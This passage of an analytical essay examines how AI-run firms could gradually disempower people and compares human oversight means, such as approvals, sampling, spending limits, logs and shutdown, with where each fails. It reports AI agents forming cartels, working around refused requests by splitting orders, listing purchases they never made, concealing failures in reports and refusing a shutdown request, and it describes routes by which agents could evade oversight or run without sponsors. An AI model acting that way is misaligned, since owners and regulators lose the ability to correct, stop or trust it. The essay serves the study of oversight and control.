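6. If enough of this happens together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case to feed themselves.

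The argument depends most on the idea that economies serve people because they need people. Companies need workers, who can quit or refuse an order, and customers, most of whom pay with their wages. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and, at the very least, not revolt. Few people think of going to work as a way of influencing the economy, because no economy has ever run without human workers.

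Suppose a town has 1,000 households, each with $50,000 a year in wages and $5,000 from savings. Together they have $55 million a year to spend, and local shops stock what these households want. If AI agents and robots take over their jobs, the households have only $5 million, and the shops will start to stock what whoever receives the other $50 million wants. That could be the same households, if they own the firms that replaced them. It could also be a few investors, or other firms buying chips and electricity.

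Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment relative when people get richer but their share of economic influence shrinks, and absolute when they can no longer afford necessities such as food and land.

The claim about harmful incentives has some experimental support, since several agents in Andon Labs' simulations formed cartels when told to maximise their bank balance. The final claim has the least support, because it requires the drift to continue for years without voters, owners or governments correcting it. Kulveit and colleagues published the argument at a leading machine learning conference as a position paper, a type of paper that argues a case rather than reporting an experiment.

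### The production web

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story with a similar ending in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Technology companies sell a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry.

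The most automated firms make deals faster than people can, so they increasingly deal with one another. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing eventually need nothing from outside their own network, which Critch calls the production web. They find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. People get plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the firms are harming anyone. By the time people realise the firms' goals differ from their own, they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

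Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and stricter countries have to loosen theirs. In a third, decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) take over within about two years. All three end the same way because firms still compete to produce more. Critch compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one person wanders off. He therefore thinks fixing or closing one company wouldn't be enough, and people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

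The story leaves out why the firms don't pay their shareholders. A firm that did what its shareholders wanted could automate everything and trade mostly with other automated firms, but it would still pay them in the end. Critch's firms don't, because training has given them goals that only loosely match anything people chose. This could happen without any board wanting it, because competition pushes each board to check its AI chief executive less often. The board then has fewer chances to notice that the firm is pursuing goals the board never intended.

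Agents seem willing to trade with one another when they have a reason to. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put groups of six agents in simulated worlds where each agent needed "energy" to keep running, without telling them how to deal with one another. In a world with no work that earned energy, the agents talked and voted but never sent each other any. In 12 worlds where they could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, they made 86 transfers in total, including some loans, though none occurred in two of those worlds. But the researchers set the puzzles and created the energy given as a reward, so all the demand came from outside the agents' economy, whereas Critch's firms eventually do without outside demand.

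Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect large markets of agents to develop by accident and to be closely connected to the human economy, so that a crash in one could spread to the other. They suggest that agents might use their own currency to limit the damage. In Critch's story, the firms use a separate currency to escape scrutiny. Which effect such a currency had would probably depend on who controlled its exchange for ordinary money, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest some human oversight of that exchange. They also point out that no single company or government can decide how separate the two economies are.

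### The intelligence curse

Governments might also neglect people whose work they no longer need. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest. Schools, roads and fair courts make people more productive, which benefits a government funded by taxes on their work, but a government funded by oil can do without much of this. Drago and Laine expect AI to give states and companies even less reason to invest in people, since AI doesn't run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers that an oil state still needs.

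Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies approached those levels, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the curse had begun.

But oil states treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had just over $8,000 in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway has saved its oil money in a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

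Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can overcome the resource curse, and they cite research suggesting that countries with fairly strong democracies avoided the political damage. Oman's rulers seem to have spent money on the public partly because they feared a revolt, but Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would restrain a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. The argument is therefore much stronger for autocracies than for countries where people can still vote a government out.

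### How owners could lose effective control

An owner can usually dismiss the management, sell her shares or close the firm, but these rights are much less useful if she can't tell when to use them. Suppose the agent running a chain of shops proposes spending $2 million on a warehouse and supports the plan with a forecast that would take a person months to check. Approving every such plan would make her review pointless, and refusing them all would stop the chain from growing. She will probably judge the agent by the chain's profits, which may reveal a bad decision only years later and leave out most harm to other people.

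*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this dependence could build up through many small decisions that each look sensible, until people are "passengers in an autonomous economy".

The owner could ask a second AI to review the manager's plans. Suppose one plan in ten is bad, and an independent adviser would catch 80% of the bad ones. Then 2% of all plans would be bad ones that the adviser missed. But an adviser that runs on the same model as the manager may make the same mistakes. If it catches only 20% of the bad plans, the share missed rises to 8% of all plans. Its advice may still be useful, but the owner could easily take the two AIs' agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

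A firm can also keep its profits instead of paying them out. This often makes owners richer, because the firm invests the money and its shares rise. An owner who wants cash can sell her shares, but this doesn't take any money out of the firm. If none of the owners can judge the investments, the firm could spend for years on projects that benefit nobody before its share price reflects this.

People with small holdings have little influence even over firms they understand. Tax Research UK (2026), a blog, argues that employee share schemes may pay workers dividends but rarely give them a say in how the company is run. Most pension savers have similarly little influence. Someone who owns a millionth of each of 500 companies can't replace the management of any of them unless many other owners join her, and the DAO votes show that few people vote when their share is tiny.

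Firms can use their money in politics too, since companies already have rights to political speech. Suppose a pollution rule would cost a group of firms $10 million a year and save 10 million people $5 each in medical bills. The public would gain $50 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lobbyist to save $5, while the firms would pay almost $10 million to stop the rule. Human-run companies already lobby like this. Agents could make it worse by writing to every legislator at very little cost, and a firm run by agents would have no managers whose own children breathe the polluted air. Shareholders might object, but only if they found out what the firm was doing.

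### A calculation with ownerless firms

In an ownerless firm, there is no shareholder to object. Such firms may not exist yet, but a simple calculation shows how they could come to hold much of the economy. Suppose they start with 1% of all capital and grow 15% a year, while the rest of the economy's capital grows 3% a year. After *t* years:

Ownerless firms' capital ÷ everyone else's capital = (1 ÷ 99) × (1.15 ÷ 1.03)ᵗ

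The two sides are equal when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1.15 ÷ 1.03), or about 42 years.

| Years | Ownerless firms' share of capital | Everyone else's capital, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 3% | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 8% | 1.8 times |
| 30 | 22% | 2.4 times |
| 42 | 51% | 3.5 times |
| 50 | 71% | 4.4 times |

People would still be about three and a half times as rich after 42 years, so their disempowerment would be relative. It could become absolute if the ownerless firms outbid people for things in fixed supply, such as land.

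The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The ownerless firms reinvest all their profits.
- They grow at 15% a year however large they become.
- Their growth neither helps nor hurts the rest of the economy.
- Nobody taxes them, dissolves them or takes them over, and nobody founds new ones.
- A group's share of capital is a fair measure of its economic power.

The constant growth rate is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. By the time ownerless firms held half of all capital, the total would be about seven times its original size and growing 9% a year. A small firm can earn 15% in a good niche, but investments that pay 15% on half the world's capital are much harder to find. At 8% growth, the firms would need about 97 years to reach half. If they grew at 15% for ten years and then slowed to 3%, their share would stay at about 3%. The starting share matters less, since firms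 that began with 0.1% would still reach half in about 63 years.

The same calculation works for any two groups whose capital grows at different rates. If people owned the fast-growing firms, people would still hold all the capital in year 42, as they did in year 0. The owners of those firms would have gone from holding 1% of the total to holding half. That would be a good reason to worry about inequality, but not about people as a whole losing their capital.

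### Whether owning the firms would be enough

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, centres his critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, on ownership. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but if AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, developers could keep making copies until competition drove those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson therefore expects a few people to end up with most of the wealth. He guesses that this, or a disaster caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to properly aligned AI.

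He also asks why competition would favour ownerless firms. An owner who wants to compete can stop supervising her agents entirely and keep her legal right to the profits. Competition therefore gives her a reason to give up her decisions but not her shares, which is a serious problem for the growth calculation. Ownerless firms would have to arise because founders walked away, records were lost or the law changed.

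The main reply is that owning firms and controlling them are separate questions, and so is how widely people share the ownership.

| | Owners can direct their firms | Owners can't direct their firms |
|---|---|---|
| Most people own shares | People share both the income and the power | People receive an income but can't change what the economy does |
| Few people own shares | A small group runs the economy | A small group receives the income, and nobody runs the economy |

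Davidson's argument about income holds in all four cases if firms pay out their profits, but it doesn't show that owners would keep control. In Zhang and Shang's experiment, agents elected a leader in the same way in all 12 worlds with paid work, but the leader could assign the work, and so had power over the others' income, in only half of them. The experiment is far too small to predict how shareholders would fare, but it illustrates how a vote can change very little.

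Shareholders could dismiss an AI manager more cheaply than a human one, who might expect a large payoff. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of it either, yet the companies still work largely for their owners' benefit. This is good evidence that owners don't need to understand everything. But today's shareholders can also rely on auditors, journalists and directors who face personal liability. If AI replaced most of these people too, owners would have fewer independent sources to warn them. Replacing one AI manager with another would also do little about problems caused by competition, since the new manager would face the same rivals.

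**Aligned agents.** An agent that truly served its owner would warn her before the firm drifted away from what she wanted. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to such agents, since people are often selfish or incompetent. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for decades, because millions of AI systems could be working on the problem. But an agent could serve a company or a government department faithfully without serving any person in it. Even perfect loyalty to individual owners wouldn't solve the problem in the pollution example. Each owner's agent could truthfully tell her that her firm would lose business if it alone cleaned up, so the owners would need a law or an agreement. Davidson expects this kind of coordination to be manageable because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and truthful AI could help them negotiate. That is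 plausible for a few dozen leaders, though they might reach an agreement that leaves everyone else out.

**Final demand.** People and governments aren't the only buyers of final products, because a new factory also counts as one when a firm buys it for its own use. This weakens the argument that firms can't profit forever by selling to one another. A firm that valued growth for its own sake could buy factories to build more factories, much like the self-copying machines in Ely and Szentes's model. Its shareholders would have strong reason to stop this and demand dividends. Demand from people is therefore a real safeguard, but it depends on their owning the firms or receiving money from taxes on them.

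In the growth calculation, a tax on 80% of the ownerless firms' growth would slow that growth to 3% and hold their share at 1%. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) simulates a similar shift of economic power towards capital held by AI. The shift starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and both taxation and cooperative ownership reduce the power AI ends up with. The model assumes that AI can accumulate its own capital, so it illustrates what taxes could do but doesn't test whether the shift will happen.

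*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI and argues that governments should act before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It wrongly cites Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most people live in abject poverty, and Oman's child mortality figures are evidence against that claim. A government that relied on a token tax would also depend on AI revenue in just the way the paper warns about. That dependence may be unavoidable if wages disappear, so it would matter a great deal whether the law also guaranteed people a share of the money. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxes on AI revenue, along with limits on how much property AI systems can own.

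A person who lives on dividends or public payments depends more on the state than a worker does, because someone with no job who loses her shares may have nothing, while a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage. Owners would therefore need to keep some political power to protect their economic power. Arbel and colleagues, who want AI-run companies to have human owners, agree that the remedy for most kinds of disempowerment will be political. They point out that the returns from automation will go to somebody whether or not the law recognises such companies.

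Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that owning today's capital doesn't guarantee a share of tomorrow's, since the most valuable assets may not exist yet. English aristocrats owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution and still lost much of their influence to factory owners. But many of them also got richer, and they lost out to other people, so the example is better evidence that wealth will move between people than that it will leave them altogether. One commenter on the post agrees that people will probably lose power but thinks this needn't be bad if AI agents also deserve a say in the future, which is a disagreement about values that economic models can't settle.

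In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing will organise, vote and sometimes fight, possibly long before AI can replace them. He thinks the future may branch or reverse, and that some of the worst disruption could come from people's reactions to the expectation of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself. This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but it offers less reassurance about the outcome, because a government that feared falling behind another country might respond to unrest by automating faster. In Critch's story, people also have little to protest about at first, since everything is getting cheaper.

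### What labour's share of income can show

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, including wages and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% of US GDP, though estimates vary with how economists treat the self-employed. It has fallen gradually in the United States since about 2000, well before companies had AI agents. *Owning the Future*, by the British think tank IPPR, attributes the expected growth of capital's share partly to automation and partly to rising land values. A further fall in the labour share would therefore be weak evidence of AI's effect unless it was concentrated in the industries that use agents most.

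Even if AI clearly caused a fall in the labour share, that wouldn't show that people were losing income overall. Suppose an economy earns $100, and wages fall from $60 to $40. The $20 that no longer goes to wages could go to pension funds that most households own, to a few billionaires, or to firms that never pay it out. The labour share is 40% in every case. To tell these cases apart, researchers would also need to know who owns the firms and how much of the profit reaches people.

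Early changes in the size of firms could be misleading too. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents can work for human managers or form organisations of their own. As agents get better at particular tasks, firms may shrink at first, because one manager can do more with their help. In this model, a boom in small companies with human bosses could be an early stage in a shift to companies without human bosses, even though it would look like good news for human control.

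## Means of human oversight and where each one fails

People can have the right to stop an AI-run firm and still fail, because they find out too late or their order has no effect. The table compares eight means of oversight.

| Means | Who acts | On what information | How fast | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | A reviewer | The agent's request | Minutes per decision | Volume and fatigue |
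| Sampling | A reviewer | A small share of decisions | Hours or days | Rare errors |
| Spending limits | A bank's software | The amount and the recipient | Instantly | Harm that costs little to cause |
| Logs and audits | An auditor, owner or court | Records of what the agent did | Weeks to years | False or unread records |
| Human directors | A director | Reports, often from the agent | Days to months | Nominees and overwork |
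| Registration of agents | Officials, and anyone who checks the register | Who owns the agent | Before it starts work | Unregistered agents and outdated entries |
| Control of payments and computing | Banks and server operators | Account activity or a court order | Minutes, once they decide to act | Other providers |
| Court-ordered dissolution | A judge | Evidence in a lawsuit | Months or years | Software that keeps running |

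### Approving every decision

Suppose a large online retailer's agents make 10,000 decisions a day, and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 833 hours a day, or 104 people working eight-hour days. At $30 an hour, each check would cost $2.50, so under the review-cost test the retailer would keep only the checks that save it more than that. A small shop could check its agent's decisions more easily. If Luna makes 50 decisions a day at Andon Market, checking them would take just over four hours, but an owner with that much time may have little reason to let an agent run the shop.

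These figures hold only if reviewers pay attention. People tend to accept automated advice even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. The most detailed evidence about agents comes from software development, where coding agents ask for permission before they run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

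A test that the software blog Hyrax describes is more informative because it used commands known to be dangerous. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline. Anthropic was arguing for automatic review, and people might guard their own files more carefully than testers do, but these caveats are less likely to explain the decline during a session. One of the retailer's reviewers would check 96 decisions a day, so she would pass the 50th by early afternoon.

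Badly designed approval requests make human review less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent do everything without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. A shop owner asked to approve an invoice for kettles would have the same difficulty if the request didn't mention that nobody had tested the kettles.

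Refusing an agent's request doesn't always stop it from pursuing the same goal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If an owner refused an order for 6,000 napkins, an agent might place six orders of 1,000 each.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. It builds on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. A manager who hasn't chosen a supplier for two years may no longer recognise a bad one. The paper suggests rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. It is a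 position paper and doesn't test these remedies on AI-run firms.

Reviewers could approve plans instead of individual steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that users read them. If the retailer's 10,000 daily decisions followed from 20 plans, and each plan took half an hour to check, the review would take ten hours. But the agent may not follow its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that even experienced developers assume it will.

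*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users may be replacing routine approval with more selective supervision. This works only if they notice when to interrupt, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that scrutiny can collapse long before any failure reveals it.

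### Checking a sample

A reviewer who checks a random 1% of the retailer's decisions needs only about eight hours a day. Sampling works well for common errors. If one decision in 100 is bad, her sample will contain about one bad decision a day, and she will soon notice the problem.

Reviewing a random 1% of decisions works badly when serious errors are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day, and one of them each day creates a serious danger, such as approving a kettle that will catch fire. The reviewer has a 1% chance of seeing that decision. She has about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of seeing none of the dangerous decisions in 30 days, and would take 100 days on average to see the first. If she also recognised only 13.6% of the dangerous decisions she saw, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, she would take about two years on average to catch one.

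A clean record can therefore be misleading. If the reviewer finds no serious errors in a month of 3,000 checks, she can be fairly confident that the agents make no more than about ten a day, but she can't rule out one or two a day.

An overseer would do better to check every decision that looks risky, such as any order from a new supplier, and sample the rest. Checking risky-looking decisions helps only with dangers the firm already knows how to recognise. Sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, so it is better at identifying a faulty agent than at preventing harm.

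### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, but this duty hasn't started yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their output and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

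The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires businesses that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also keep each system's logs for at least six months.

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists hiring, managing workers and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Ordinary purchasing and shop pricing don't appear to be high-risk. A human would probably have to oversee the agent Mona's interviews with baristas in Stockholm, but not its order for 3,000 rubber gloves. A European firm with no human decision maker probably couldn't lawfully use an agent to hire staff, although the law doesn't require a person to approve each hire.

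According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In July 2026, an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October, only one standard had appeared.

The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses too much on providers and neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance. This seems right, since a reviewer who knows about automation bias still has 96 decisions to check. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, usually requiring two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Applying that rule to all the retailer's decisions would take 208 reviewers.

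### Limits on money and computing

A bank can enforce a spending limit without waiting for a person, much as circuit breakers pause share trading automatically. The limit needs to cover total spending as well as single payments. If a bank blocked only payments above $500, an agent could split a $5,000 order into ten payments of $500. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop the agent after four payments.

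Spending limits do little to prevent harm that is cheap to cause. An email proposing a cartel costs nothing, and 50 untested kettles at $10 each would fit within the $500 limit. If the limit is too low, the agent will keep asking the owner to raise it, and she may start approving those requests as carelessly as any others.

Banks and server operators can also cut an agent off completely, because it can't run a business without money and computing. This would be harder if agents paid for their own operation. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that earns enough to cover its running costs and continues without a human sponsor, even if its founder loses interest or dies.

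Qu and colleagues know of no complete example but think one is possible in the near term. Luna, the AI that ran Andon Market, cost more than the shop's total sales. But AI prices are falling, and an agent would need only one narrow line of profitable work to pay for itself.

Cloud companies and governments could make such agents rarer, but Qu and colleagues doubt that they could prevent them entirely, because an agent might operate across several providers and countries, making laws aimed at one company or place less effective. They suggest monitoring unusual automated purchases of computing and making it possible to freeze an agent's funds. They also propose that people who materially enable or benefit from such a system remain liable, especially where required safeguards are missing. Freezing funds would probably work best against firms that need ordinary money for rent and supplies, but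 it would also stop the wages of any human staff, so a court would need a way to pay them.

### Separate markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed partly separating agents' trade from the rest of the economy. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents deal with one another. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. The researchers want protections in place beforehand because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, which will often be too fast for humans to oversee live.

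If agents used a separate currency and people oversaw only its exchange for ordinary money, there would be far fewer transactions to check. Suppose agents make 10,000 trades a day among themselves but exchange their currency for dollars only 50 times. One person spending five minutes on each exchange could check all 50 in just over four hours. People who held none of the agents' currency would also have some protection if it collapsed.

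The main weakness is that the market has to be open to be useful, as Tomašev and colleagues accept. An agent that sells data to other agents could do most of its business inside the market, but a café needs ordinary money whenever it buys bread or sells coffee. Checking the exchanges also wouldn't reveal whether agents had used their market to agree on the prices they charge people outside it. The proposal is therefore more promising as a way to contain a crash than as a way to supervise individual businesses like the café.

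### Logs, directors and registers

An agent's own notes are weak evidence of what it did. Vendo's notes for Fortune, for example, listed purchases it hadn't made. An auditor could catch this by comparing the notes with bank statements and suppliers' invoices, which the agent doesn't write. It is harder to check why an agent did something. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' written reasoning didn't reflect what drove their actions, and in which their reports concealed failures.

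Someone also has to read the logs, as Knight Capital's 97 unread error emails showed. Six months of records from the retailer would cover about 1.8 million decisions, so an auditor would need software to search them. If a job applicant learned after nine months that a hiring agent had discriminated against her, the business might already have deleted the logs.

A human director has the authority to change how a firm operates, and may be personally liable if she neglects her duties. But she may know little beyond what the agent reports. A nominee director with 4,000 companies, like the two LoPucki cites, could give each only half an hour in a 2,000-hour working year. A law requiring human directors would do more good if it also limited how many companies each director could serve and gave directors independent access to the firm's bank records and off-switch.

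Registering an agent gives officials someone to contact, but doesn't show them what the agent is doing. The entry may also be out of date as soon as the owner changes the model or its prompt. A register works best if other organisations refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The AI Act partly requires this by generally barring public bodies from using high-risk systems that are missing from the EU's database. Payment companies could also refuse unregistered agents, though an owner could still pay a nominee to register one.

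### Shutting an agent down

Dissolving a company can take months and may leave its software running. If a judge fears that the company will move its money in the meantime, it would be better to freeze its accounts first and decide on dissolution later. Delaware's draft bill addresses the software too, by requiring applicants to swear that they can terminate their agents.

At Fortune's event, a staff member asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. According to Lichtenberg, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs visibly hesitated, then said with a smile that a self-preservation instinct "might be great news". Such an instinct would probably be a problem for an owner who needed to stop her agent.

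Whether the refusal was a fault depends on the staff member's authority, which Lichtenberg doesn't report. Refusing someone without authority isn't a fault in itself, since an agent that shut down for anyone who asked would let a competitor close a shop with one message. Vendo was also right to be suspicious, because journalists were trying to trick it and one had forged a letter. A well-designed agent would still pass the request on to its owner.

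Vendo's refusal to shut down for a stranger doesn't show whether it would have refused Andon Labs, which would have been a serious fault. An agent that obeys only its owner and an agent that resists every shutdown would both refuse a stranger. Andon Labs could find out by giving the order itself. The off-switch should be in the software around the model, where it can cut off the agent's tools and payments whether or not the agent cooperates.

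Staff may also need the power to pause an agent, even if they have no right to shut it down. If a shop assistant sees a kettle smoking, she should be able to stop all kettle sales immediately. If she is wrong, the shop loses a few hours of sales before the owner reverses her decision. If she is right but has to wait for the owner, someone's house could burn down.

### Agents that obey the law

Some researchers want agents themselves to provide part of the oversight. Gervais and Nay, for example, propose training agents to follow the law. Such an agent would check its own decisions as it made them, so the firm wouldn't need 104 reviewers. Qu and colleagues also expect agents that have internalised legal and ethical limits to be less likely to choose crime when it is profitable. But they don't consider this a complete safeguard, because the pressure to earn money continues for as long as the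 agent operates.

If the retailer's agents obeyed the law in 99.99% of their decisions, they would still break it once a day. Compliance may also vary by offence. In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud but repeatedly organised cartels.

An agent could refuse to commit clear crimes and ask a lawyer about doubtful cases, which would bring back human approval for far fewer decisions. But the agent would have to recognise which cases were doubtful. Obeying the law also wouldn't prevent harm that the law allows, such as keeping prices high by watching competitors without making an agreement with them.

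### What large companies disclose

Few large companies publicly acknowledge the risk of losing human control over decisions. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. One was loss of human agency, which includes delegating key decisions to AI. Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it, all in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. The researchers estimate that 0.4% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge it.

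The study measures whether companies acknowledge the risk, which may not match how they handle it. Of the 100 largest, 96 had put AI into their operations or products, and 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to link it to a particular risk. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing about how most large users of AI keep people in control.

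Saeri and colleagues want companies to disclose which AI risks they face and what they are doing about each. They cite evidence that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report the figures. Human control is harder to measure than emissions. If companies reported how many AI decisions a person had approved, careless approvals would also count as oversight. It would be more useful to plant known errors among the decisions and report how many the reviewers caught.
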